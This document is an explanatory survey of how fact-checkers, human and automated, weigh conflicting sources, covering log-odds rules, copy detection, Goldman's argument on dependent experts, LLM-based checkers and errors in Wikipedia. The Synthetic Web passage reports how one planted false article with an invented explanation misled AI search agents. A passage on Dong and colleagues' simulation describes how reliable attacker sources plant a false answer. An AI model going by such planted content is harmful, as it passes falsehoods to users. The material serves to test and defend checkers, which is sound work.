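The simplest way to combine sources is a majority vote, in which a checker accepts a claim if more sources support it than refute it. This works well if the sources are about equally accurate and don't rely on each other. If each of five such sources is right about 70% of yes-or-no claims, the majority is right about 84% of them, and adding more such sources brings the figure closer to 100%. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. But a vote gives an unreliable blog as much weight as a careful archive, and it counts a copied page as new evidence.

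### Adding up independent sources

A better rule works with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim that is 80% likely to be true has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero if the claim is as likely to be true as false, positive if it is probably true, and negative if it is probably false.

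Suppose a source takes a side on a claim and is right with probability a, whether the claim is true or false. It then supports the claim with probability a if the claim is true, and with probability 1 − a if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, the source's support multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

new odds = old odds × a / (1 − a)

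Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(a / (1 − a))

A source that contradicts the claim subtracts the same amount. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero because it is no better than a coin toss.

A checker can add up the weights of several sources if the sources are independent. Sources are independent if, among true claims and among false ones, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Independent sources can still agree most of the time, because each is usually right. Two that are each right five times out of six will agree on 72% of yes-or-no claims.

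Suppose an AI answer claims that the invented Ostwick Museum is free on Sundays. The museum's website, which is right about 95% of such claims, refutes it, and three travel sites, each right about 70% of them, support it. The website has a weight of 2.94 and each travel site a weight of 0.85. The checker starts from even odds:

| Evidence | Log-odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
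| Website refutes, three independent travel sites support | −0.40 | 40% |
| Website refutes, four independent travel sites support | 0.44 | 61% |
| Website refutes, four travel sites support but all copied one original | −2.10 | 11% |

A majority vote would accept the claim in all three cases.

A small change in the accuracy figures can reverse the result. If the museum's website is right 90% of the time instead of 95%, the claim with three supporters ends at 59% and the verdict flips. Rating services can disagree about a single outlet by far more than five points. The result also depends on the starting odds. If 90% of the AI model's claims of this kind are true, the same four sources, with their original accuracy figures, leave the claim at 86%. Very high accuracy figures are especially risky, because no amount of contrary evidence could outweigh a source rated at 100%.

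Many questions have more than two possible answers. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a source with accuracy a the weight ln(na / (1 − a)), where n is the number of possible wrong answers, all assumed equally likely. With n = 1, this is the log-odds weight. With a larger n, agreement counts for much more, because separate sources will rarely give the same wrong answer. Suppose the 95% source says the museum opened in 1913, three 70% sources say 1931, and there are 50 possible wrong years. The formula gives 1931 a probability of more than 99.9%. But in practice, wrong years aren't equally likely. Someone who gets 1913 wrong is more likely to write 1931 than 1876, so three sources could fairly easily make the same mistake.

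### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when several outlets seem to confirm a story but all got it from the same place. This can mislead a checker. For example, a false report that Paul Pogba had quit the French team passed from Middle Eastern outlets to The Sun and then to Indian news channels.

A checker could therefore have found four outlets with the story, and Pogba's denial. If it rated each outlet as 70% accurate and the denial as 95% accurate, the sums would be the same as in the museum example. The story would be 61% likely if all four outlets had done their own reporting, but 11% likely if they had all repeated one report. The Sun pointed out that other outlets had also run the story, but this is evidence for the story only if those outlets did some of their own checking.

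*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) lists false stories that spread across sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Each copy makes a search more likely to return the story, which matters a great deal if a checker passes any claim with one supporting page.

A checker often suspects copying without being sure of it. Dong and colleagues handle this by counting sources one at a time and reducing each one's weight according to the probability that it copied from a source already counted. The discount for each earlier source is

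1 − cP

where P is the probability that one of the two copied from the other, and c is the share of its answers that a copier copies. With P = 0.4 and c = 0.8, three supporters count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46 sources, or 2.14 in total. If the three travel sites were dependent to this degree, the claim about free Sundays would be about 24% likely.

### Estimating accuracy and copying together

Most sources don't come with an accuracy figure, so truth-discovery algorithms estimate one by comparing many sources' answers to many questions. They treat a source as accurate if its answers seem true, and an answer as probably true if accurate sources give it. Each estimate depends on the other, so the algorithms start with a guess and repeat the calculation.

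An early example is TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues presented in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007). According to Dong and colleagues, TruthFinder scores an answer by the probability that at least one of its sources is right, and ignores sources that give other answers. The three travel sites' answer would score 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. The museum's website would give the opposite answer a score of 95%, but the two answers can't both be right. TruthFinder lowers its confidence with a "dampening factor", but this doesn't distinguish copiers from independent sources.

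Dong and colleagues try to work out which sources copied. Two accurate sources will share many true answers anyway, so shared truths are weak evidence of copying. Shared errors are much stronger evidence, for the same reason that a teacher becomes suspicious when two students make the same strange mistake. The table applies their formula to sources that are wrong 20% of the time and copiers that copy 80% of their answers:

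| Two sources' answers to a question | Effect on the odds of copying, with 100 possible wrong answers | Effect with one possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | Multiplied by 1.2 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Same false answer | Multiplied by 400 | Multiplied by 4.2 |
| Different answers | Divided by 5 | Divided by 5 |

The last column covers yes-or-no claims, where a shared error is only about a hundredth as informative about copying. Checkers that reduce every page to a stance would therefore be much more likely to detect copying if they kept the exact dates, numbers and names on each page.

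The full algorithm has five steps:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Estimate the probability that each pair of sources is dependent, and which of the two is more likely to be the copier. A source is probably the copier if the answers it shares are much more or less accurate than its answers overall.
3. Add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, with discounts for probable copying.
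4. Turn the totals into probabilities, and set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers.
5. Pick the most likely answer to each question. Repeat from step 2 until the accuracies settle or the chosen answers start switching back and forth.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources on where five computer scientists worked. Source A is right about all five. D and E copied from C, with some errors:

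| Researcher | Right answer (sources that gave it) | Wrong answers (sources that gave them) |
|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT (A, C, D) | Berkeley (B), MS (E) |
| Dewitt | MSR (A, B) | UWisc (C, D, E) |
| Bernstein | MSR (all five) | None |
| Carey | UCI (A) | AT&T (B), BEA (C, D, E) |
| Halevy | Google (A, B) | UW (C, D, E) |

A majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. If C, D and E count as little more than one source, the right answers win for Dewitt and Halevy, and the answers for Carey are roughly in a three-way tie. The accuracy estimates then break the tie in favour of A. After 11 rounds, A's estimated accuracy is 97% and C's is 40%. Without the search for copying, C and D would look like the most accurate sources, and their errors would gain even more weight.

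The method also did well on real data. Dong and colleagues tested it on a dataset from the TruthFinder researchers, with author lists from 877 online bookstores for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting found the right authors for 71 books. Weighting bookstores by accuracy raised this to 79, and also allowing for copying raised it to 87. A version that treated similar author lists as partial support for each other reached 89, compared with 83 for TruthFinder.

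Bookstores that others copied weren't especially reliable. When Dong and colleagues took a majority vote among the ten stores with the largest number of probable copiers, the vote was right for 58% of the books. A checker therefore shouldn't assume that a page is accurate just because many others repeat it.

### When truth discovery fails

These algorithms assume that an independent source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. For yes-or-no claims, this means the source is right more than half the time. The assumption fails when an error is widely held. The algorithm accepts the error in the first round, then raises its accuracy estimates for the sources that repeat it and lowers them for those that are right. More rounds make the error harder to correct. The algorithm also stops counting the shared error as strong evidence of copying, because it now treats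 the error as true.

Weighting sources by accuracy can make results worse if the algorithm ignores copying. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, TruthFinder and a version of Dong and colleagues' method without copying detection both did worse than a majority vote. On the bookstore data, accuracy weights alone did better than a majority vote, so the harm seems to depend on who copies from whom.

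Dong and colleagues also simulated attackers trying to plant one false answer among 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 attackers failed when all the others copied every answer from one of them. Four attackers succeeded when the one being copied was right about everything else and the other three copied 80% of its answers and picked the rest at random. An attacker that is reliable on other questions is therefore much more dangerous than a crowd of obvious copies.

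Outdated facts can look like evidence of copying. Two websites that separately and correctly named Lena Varga as the museum's director in 2023 now share a false answer. Dong and colleagues designed their method for facts that rarely change. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes an extension that uses each source's update history and also scores how quickly the source picks up a change.

A checker with one claim and ten search results has too little data for any of this. Dong and colleagues looked for copying only between bookstores with at least ten books in common, which left 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs. A checker of AI answers would similarly need a record of what the same sites published on many earlier questions.

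The choice of algorithm also matters. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues conclude in *VERA* that no single truth-discovery method suits every case. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) reports that Dong and colleagues' method can give different vote counts between runs, because the discounts depend on the order in which it counts sources that are equally likely to be dependent. Putting the sources in alphabetical order makes the results repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate.

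### Goldman's argument about followers

Philosophers have asked a similar question about human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree. Goldman's main counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru, but a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

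The argument uses Bayes' theorem. If experts X and Y both believe a claim H, the novice should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, not H)]

The left-hand ratio measures how much X's opinion counts on its own. The right-hand ratio compares the probability that Y agrees with X when the claim is true with the probability that Y agrees when it is false. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities are 1, so Y's opinion adds nothing.

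Y doesn't have to be a perfect follower for this to happen. Suppose a newspaper reprints 80% of a news agency's stories, whether or not they are true. The ratio is still 0.8/0.8 = 1. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". If the newspaper checks the stories and reprints 80% of the true ones but only 40% of the false ones, the ratio is 2, and its agreement adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds.

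The number of experts who agree can therefore count even if they aren't fully independent. An expert adds support by reaching the conclusion separately, for example through a different experiment, or by examining another expert's reasons critically enough to catch some mistakes. But a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Goldman wouldn't tell a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, assuming that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

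The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties, so independence is a poor default. Dong and colleagues' method found probable copying in 508 of the 2,916 pairs of bookstores, or about 17%, which gives Goldman's view some support for sources other than experts.

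### Replies to Goldman

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions that aren't independent are always worthless as further evidence. Coady argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and offers a qualified defence of counting experts. The calculation for a non-discriminating reflector is hard to dispute, though, so it is more useful to ask how often real followers fit that description.

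Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who follow a source still add some evidence if they think for themselves. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) illustrates her argument with students in a logic exam. If Chad copies Beth's answer after checking it, or because he has good reason to think she is reliable, his agreement gives an onlooker some extra reason to believe the answer. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) gives a similar example, in which two experts separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. Their agreement is better evidence than one expert's opinion, even though both relied on the book.

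Barnett thinks a principle close to Goldman's survives these examples. On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another if an onlooker who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. Chad's checking matters because he might have disagreed. Suppose Beth is right 70% of the time, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer. If he agrees with her, the probability that the answer is right rises from 70% to 82%. If he instead checked her answers but never changed any, his agreement would add nothing.

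Opinions can be dependent even when nobody copied. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One other person uses head movements, which are just as reliable. If the millions say a chicken is male and the other person says it is female, each answer is equally likely to be right, because the millions were bound to agree with each other and so count as one source.

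More independence doesn't necessarily make agreement more trustworthy. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that it does, other things being equal. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that Dellsén's proof assumes that more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. If they are instead equally likely to agree on a false claim, more independence makes agreement less trustworthy.

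Agreement between sources can be stronger evidence when they are less independent. Two independent reporters who are each right 70% of the time will both support 49% of true claims and 9% of false ones, a ratio of 5.4. Suppose two others with the same individual accuracy consult each other, and both support 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The ratio is now 6, so their agreement is slightly better evidence.

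Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, objects more broadly that if independence is so easy to assume, a scientist could push support for a claim to its upper limit by repeating almost the same experiment. Hudson considers this absurd, partly because similar experiments can agree for shared reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. The objection seems stronger against assuming independence than against the log-odds rule itself, since two experiments with the same faulty instrument tend to go wrong together and so aren't independent in the required sense. Checkers face the same problem when two newspapers phone the museum and reach the same misinformed receptionist. Neither newspaper has copied the other, but both will print the same mistake.

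## How well do automated checkers settle conflicts between sources?

The log-odds rule needs an accuracy figure for every source, which a checker rarely has for pages it has just found through a web search. Many checkers instead give a language model the conflicting passages, sometimes with information about who published each page, and prompt it for a verdict.

### Adding information about the publisher

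Ge and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral, on the claims in CONFACT. For each claim, a keyword search picked the five most relevant paragraphs from the retrieved pages, and the model was asked whether the claim was true and answered yes or no.

Some methods used only the paragraphs. The model answered directly, explained its reasoning first, or was told to find and ignore misleading passages. In the majority-vote method, it answered separately for each paragraph, and the most common answer became the final one.

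Other methods added ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check at one of three points. Filtering removed pages from outlets with low credibility. Weighting added 0.8 times a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score, so paragraphs from trusted outlets were more likely to reach the model. The third method put a background note on the publisher beside each paragraph. The table shows accuracy on the 287 claims where human annotators had confirmed a conflict:

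| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.0% | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Told to ignore misleading passages | 69.7% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Low-credibility sources filtered out | 69.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| Paragraphs weighted by credibility | 67.3% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Direct answer with background notes | 72.8% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Reasoning first | 76.0% | 72.5% | 73.9% |
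| Reasoning first with background notes | 78.4% | 72.5% | 77.0% |

Majority voting's top accuracy score is misleading because 236 of the 287 claims are false, so a program that always answered "no" would score 82.2%. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight, so a model that misses most of either scores poorly. Majority voting scored 49.1, compared with 63.8 to 67.9 for direct answers. Together, the two scores imply that the vote accepted only 2 of the 51 true claims, so it hardly settled conflicts at all.

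Credibility information helped most when the model saw it while answering. When the models answered directly, background notes led to eight more correct answers from Llama, seven more from Mistral and two more from Qwen. The largest gain in accuracy was 3.1 percentage points, for Mistral when it reasoned first. Ge and colleagues describe a ten-point gain in F1 for Llama on their larger set of 611 claims, but comparing the same method with and without notes shows a gain of about three points at most.

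Filtering made almost no difference, and weighting made all three models less accurate. Ge and colleagues note that a credible outlet's paragraph may contain little about the claim, while a page from a less credible outlet can contain context the model needs. A single score also leaves out details that a written note can include, such as which subjects an outlet has got wrong before.

Even with notes, models sometimes sided with the answer that more pages supported. In a sample of Llama's errors, Ge and colleagues found cases where three low-credibility sources outweighed one authoritative source. Giving the models ten paragraphs instead of five didn't generally help, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 72.5% to 57.1% when the model reasoned before answering.

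### Scoring each piece of evidence

A newer checker scores every item of evidence before combining them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, describe a procedure with six steps:

1. Put all the evidence into a common format that keeps the text along with details such as web addresses and user ratings.
2. Have a language model label each item's stance as support, refute or irrelevant. The model also gives four scores from 0 to 1, for how directly the item addresses the claim, how well it matches the claim's people, dates, places and numbers, how reliable its source is, and how much factual information it adds.
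3. Average the four scores to get the item's quality, q.
4. Add up q for the supporting items and for the refuting items. The side with the higher total wins, and a tie goes to "refuted".
5. Drop weak items from the winning side and ask the model whether the rest establish the claim. If they don't, the verdict is "refuted".
6. If they do, check the supporting items again. The claim fails if they only quote a rumour, repeat a headline, or concern a different person or time.

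The last step addresses a common mistake. A simple stance model could easily count a page that reports "a viral post says Pogba has quit" as support for the claim, because the page contains the claim's words.

The sum in step 4 is cruder than the log-odds rule. Suppose the Ostwick Museum's website says the museum charges on Sundays and has a quality score of 0.95, while three travel sites that score 0.5 each say Sunday entry is free. The sum favours the travel sites by 1.5 to 0.95. The log-odds rule, with the accuracy figures used earlier, would favour the museum even if the travel sites were independent. A CoVer score can't exceed 1, so no source can count more than twice as much as one that scores 0.5.

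CoVer also doesn't give less weight to sources that copy each other. Its final check could reject travel pages that openly repeat a rumour. But if each page states the copied claim as fact, the check can't compare them with the museum's website, which contradicts them, because it looks only at the supporting evidence.

Source reliability makes up only a quarter of each score, which limits reputation's influence on the verdict. Raising an item's reliability from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.15 to its overall score. The exact weights seem to matter little, since changing them moved macro F1 by no more than 1.3 points on any dataset.

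Zhang and colleagues ran CoVer and the rival methods with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same evidence. On the CONFACT claims with confirmed conflicts, CoVer was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for Ge and colleagues' method. CoVer accepted only about 4% of the false claims but rejected 47% of the true ones.

### Why 86.0% accuracy can be misleading

Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, ContraNote, from Community Notes on the social network X. Users of Community Notes write notes that add context to a post or argue that it isn't misleading, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. The researchers selected 33,686 posts that had notes on both sides and used the ratings to label them:

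| Label | Rule | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Users rated at least one note calling the post misleading as helpful | 27,445 |
| Supported | Users rated every note calling the post misleading as unhelpful, and most notes said it wasn't misleading | 6,241 |

"Supported" therefore means that users rejected the objections, which doesn't show that the post is true. In a third of the conflicts the researchers examined by hand, the opposing note argued that the post didn't need a note, for example because it was satire or opinion. Three trained annotators agreed with the labels on 94.2% of 500 posts, but they saw the notes too, so their agreement is better evidence that the labels match the discussion than that they match the facts.

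CoVer's accuracy on this task was 86.0%, but its balanced accuracy was only 64.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two labels:

(31.4% of supported posts + 97.6% of refuted posts) / 2 = 64.5%

About 81.5% of the posts in ContraNote are refuted, so a program that labelled every post "refuted" would have an ordinary accuracy of about 81.5% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. CoVer's ordinary accuracy of 86.0% is only about 4.5 percentage points higher. It reached that figure despite missing more than two-thirds of the supported posts, because they are a small part of the dataset.

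Ge and colleagues' method had lower accuracy than CoVer (82.8%) but higher balanced accuracy (76.1%). It recognized 65.7% of supported posts and 86.5% of refuted ones. At these rates, CoVer is more accurate only if more than about 76% of posts are refuted. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. The published rates are consistent with a test sample of about 200 posts, far fewer than the full dataset.

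Claims in AI answers usually have the opposite imbalance, because most of them are true. If 95% were true and CoVer's rates stayed the same, it would reject about 70% of all claims, and more than 90% of the rejected claims would be true. The rates would probably differ for ordinary claims, which are less disputed than these posts. Still, a developer should check how often a checker rejects true claims before using it on AI answers.

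CoVer's input can include the ratings that produced the labels. To test for shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that labels a post "refuted" whenever a helpful note says the post is misleading. By the dataset's definitions, the rule should have labelled every post correctly, but it did no better than always answering "refuted". The test may therefore not have used the ratings as described.

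### Larger models and more roles

A developer could also try to improve a checker by using a larger model, asking the same model several times, or giving several models different roles. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues compared these options on 300 claims from AVeriTeC in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). They gave every procedure the same evidence to remove differences in retrieval. The evidence was usually eight passages, some written for the claim and others for unrelated claims.

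In the multi-role procedure, called a Tribunal, two models look for evidence and must quote it exactly. A program checks that the quotations are real. Another model, the auditor, then reads each quotation without knowing which side proposed it or what it is supposed to show. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor interprets the quotation the same way as the model that proposed it, and abstains if it accepts none.

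| Procedure | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Correct on conflicting claims (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 7 |
| The same model, majority of five answers | 196 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 1 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 157 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion parameters | 99 | 0 |
| Tribunal, six combinations of models | 153–164 | 0 |

The larger Qwen model did worse mainly because it chose "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller one. When the models did decide, the larger was right 81% of the time and the smaller 75%. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the dataset's annotators had, but the larger one did not.

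This is weak evidence against larger models in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the instructions using the smaller model, ran compressed versions of all the models, and switched off their reasoning. Their results show that a larger model isn't always a better checker, and that how readily a checker gives a verdict can affect its score more than how well it reads the evidence does.

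The Tribunal did better as a second opinion. Using its verdict when it reached one, and the smaller Qwen model's answer otherwise, got 195 claims right, about the same as the vote of five and at a similar cost. The Tribunal also records quotations that a person can inspect, although Pavlíček and colleagues didn't have people check whether those quotations justified the verdicts.

The judging models' instructions included a sensible rule for copied evidence: "Conflicting evidence must be exposed, not outvoted by repeated or copied passages." But Pavlíček and colleagues didn't run a version without this rule or deliberately add copies to the evidence, so their study doesn't show whether the rule works. All the procedures did very badly on the claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. This may be partly because AVeriTeC also uses that label for cherry-picked claims, while the instructions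 reserved it for sources that contradict each other about the same point.

Models from different companies weren't very independent either. Gemma and the larger Qwen model were both right or both wrong on about 89% of the claims, compared with about 50% expected from their accuracy if their errors were independent. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 115 times out of 124. Two checkers that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

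### Finding the other side

A checker that runs its own searches also has to find the conflicting evidence and recognize that it matters. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with AI agents that could search and read articles about invented worlds. The researchers generated 15,476 articles on 77 websites and made 43% of the sites unreliable. The agents answered 587 questions with and without one extra false article, which was the top result of their first search.

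That one false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 48.4% to 16.7%. The true information was still available, and the agents had instructions to be skeptical and compare sources. GPT-5 made about the same number of searches and page views whether or not the false article was present, averaging 6.5 and 6.6. People who answered 50 of the questions with the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

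In one example, at least four independent articles put the maximum fine under an invented law at $2.5 million. A false article put it at $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist, and claimed that the lower figure came from an earlier draft of the law. GPT-4o read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. In some attempts, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure.

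The article is dangerous because of its explanation about the earlier draft. Wikipedia's essay on when sources are wrong treats a source as more credible if it explains why others disagree. That is often sensible, but anyone can invent an explanation, so a checker has to verify it too. Here, the checker could have looked for the supposed study or the final text of the law.

Shah and Ozgur added the false article and put it first at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much its position mattered. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, and current models may do better. The agents were answering questions rather than checking claims, so a checker could do better or worse. If a checker searched for the claim that the fine is $8.7 million, the search would favour the only page with that figure.

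One remedy is to search for the opposite of the claim as well. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) had a language model write a negated version of each claim, then searched Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed, and Google for both versions. They kept the sentences closest in meaning to the claim and gave them to five models for a verdict. With Google as the source, the extra search raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 45.3% to 49.5% on AVeriTeC, and from 49.2% to 51.7% on a set of health claims. Most other changes were also small gains, but accuracy sometimes fell. With Wikipedia as the source, the largest Llama model dropped from 37.9% to 34.0% on AVeriTeC.

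It isn't clear that finding opposing evidence caused the gains, because the two negations that Biswas and Uzuner give as examples don't contradict the original claims. One turns "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into a claim that a surplus decreases it, and both could be true. The other turns a claim that 5% of perinatal deaths are due to low birth weight into one that 95% are not, which means the same thing. A second search with different wording may help just by finding more pages. A better query for the first example would be "B12 deficiency does not increase homocysteine".

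The method also ranks the final sentences by their similarity to the original claim, which could favour pages that repeat the claim over pages that correct it in other words. Adding sources didn't always help. Combining all three sources raised the largest Llama model's accuracy on AVeriTeC to 57.4%, from 44.4% with Google alone. On LIAR, a set of political claims, it lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 32.0%.

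### Writing out the reasoning

A model that has found both sides of a conflict still has to work out how they relate. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models to do this in three written steps. The model first records whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, along with a key fact and a rough rating of the source. It then picks one of the five conflict types from CONFLICTS. Finally, it writes an answer with citations or refuses because the evidence is insufficient.

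Training used 862 examples, and the test used 736 others. The researchers scored refusals with an F1 measure that rewards a model for refusing when the documents can't support an answer and penalizes it for refusing when they can. The untrained models scored at most 0.429, and the trained ones at least 0.826. When the instructions were short, models trained only on the final answers did worse than those trained on the full reasoning, which suggests the written steps helped.

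The trained models' factual grounding scores also rose to between 0.86 and 0.88 under the shortest instructions, from at most 0.11 before training. Some of the gain may come from learning to add citations, because the score requires every claim to have both a supporting document and a citation. The score also doesn't measure whether the supported claims are true, and a model that refuses to answer at the right times may still be unable to choose between two confidently written pages that contradict each other. That ability matters most for misinformation, which only 37 of the 736 test examples involved.

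Written reasoning makes errors easier to locate. If the model names Varga because it labelled the conflict "complementary" instead of "outdated", a developer can see that the model didn't misread the pages. But Mishra and colleagues derived the source ratings from web addresses, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to trust a familiar site without considering where the page got its information.

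### When should reputation decide?

Information about publishers is most useful when two pages contradict each other and neither gives evidence the checker can verify, as with the BBC and Mehr News stories before Pogba commented. The checker can then reasonably favour the outlet with the better record.

Information about a source's reputation can mislead a checker even when the evidence can settle the question. One of the CONFACT questions was whether the British deficit had come down under the Conservatives. The fact-checking charity Full Fact had data showing that it had. A page from Tax Research UK suggested the opposite, and Llama followed it after an AI-written background note wrongly described Tax Research UK as highly reliable. The deficit is a published figure, so a checker could have looked it up without deciding which organisation to trust.

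Another CONFACT question was whether climate change had made hurricanes more frequent. Two pages gave opposite answers using different datasets, and Llama chose the page that shared more keywords with the question. Both pages could be right about their own data, so the checker needed to compare what the datasets measured. Choosing the more prestigious publisher wouldn't have been much better than matching keywords.

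A checker can also reject a claim because it wrongly links the claim to an unreliable source. Pavlíček and colleagues had one Tribunal check the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" after they removed the relevant evidence. It found a passage about an unrelated story from a prank website called React 365, mistook that site for the source of the vegan claim, and marked the claim as refuted.

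A checker should therefore first check whether the pages are about the same thing and the same date, then look for a primary record, and rely on reputation only if a conflict remains. Researchers could test this by swapping the publishers' names while keeping the passages the same. If the text contains decisive evidence, the verdict shouldn't change. For example, a local blog with a photograph of Varga's leaving notice from June 2025 is better evidence about the current director than the museum's staff page from 2023, even though almost any site rating would rank the museum higher.

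## How often are reference texts and answer keys themselves wrong?

Researchers measure the accuracy of a model or a checker by comparing its output with a source they assume is right, usually a reference text such as Wikipedia or an answer key (a list of questions with their accepted answers). Audits of both have found problems in anywhere from a few percent of entries to more than a quarter.

### Why checkers rely on Wikipedia

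Wikipedia is useful as a reference text because it covers a huge range of subjects and anyone can download a fixed copy. Research groups that use the same copy can repeat each other's work, whereas a web search may return different pages every day. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual accuracy tests, uses Wikipedia for another reason. One of its tests measures what models remember without searching, and every answer must be supported by Wikipedia because models have probably seen it in training. This requirement makes the questions fair but doesn't show that the answers are right.

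*FActScore* assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself. Under this assumption, a checker can stop at the first relevant passage because no other passage could change the verdict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates the assumption.

Min and colleagues warned that their method doesn't suit sources that often conflict. They traced one of Perplexity's mistakes to the Wikipedia article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala. A table in the article correctly listed one debut director award for the film *Kick*, but a sentence in the text mentioned "various" awards, and Perplexity repeated it. A checker would pass this false claim if it found the sentence but reject it if it found the table.

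### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often this happens. They built a system called CLAIRE, which takes one fact from Wikipedia and looks for anything else in Wikipedia that contradicts it:

1. CLAIRE searches all of Wikipedia, including tables, for passages related to the fact.
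2. A language model compares the passages with the fact and uses what it learns to plan the next search. In the researchers' tests, CLAIRE could take ten steps and retrieved 15 passages per search.
3. If a name or term is unclear, CLAIRE gathers background to tell apart people with the same name, or has the model explain the term.
4. CLAIRE gives the fact a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and a person reviews the evidence.

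The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. It flagged 44, and people confirmed a contradiction for 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error at 99% confidence is

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

so the interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues calculate that this would amount to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across the encyclopedia.

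The estimate is a lower bound because people reviewed only the facts that CLAIRE flagged, so any contradictory fact it missed was counted as consistent. CLAIRE's published scores on a separate test set imply that it caught about 168 of 196 known contradictions, or 86%. But annotators used CLAIRE's findings to label that set, so its true detection rate is probably lower.

Human review was necessary because almost half of the flags were false alarms. In a similar case from the researchers' larger dataset, one article equates the five-cent New York subway fare of 1904 with $2 in 2023 money and another equates it with $1.70, a difference that may just be rounding. CLAIRE also confused people who share a name.

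The 3.3% figure counts statements that contradict another statement in Wikipedia, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. At least one article is wrong, and an editor has to consult an outside record to find out which. One false statement can also contradict several true ones, which would all count as inconsistent. An error that appears only once, or that every article repeats, contradicts nothing and isn't counted.

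Even a low rate of contradictions in a reference text matters when answers are long. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study contained about 35 claims each. If Wikipedia contradicted itself on 3.3% of them, a checker could judge about one claim in an average biography either true or false, depending on which passage the checker found.

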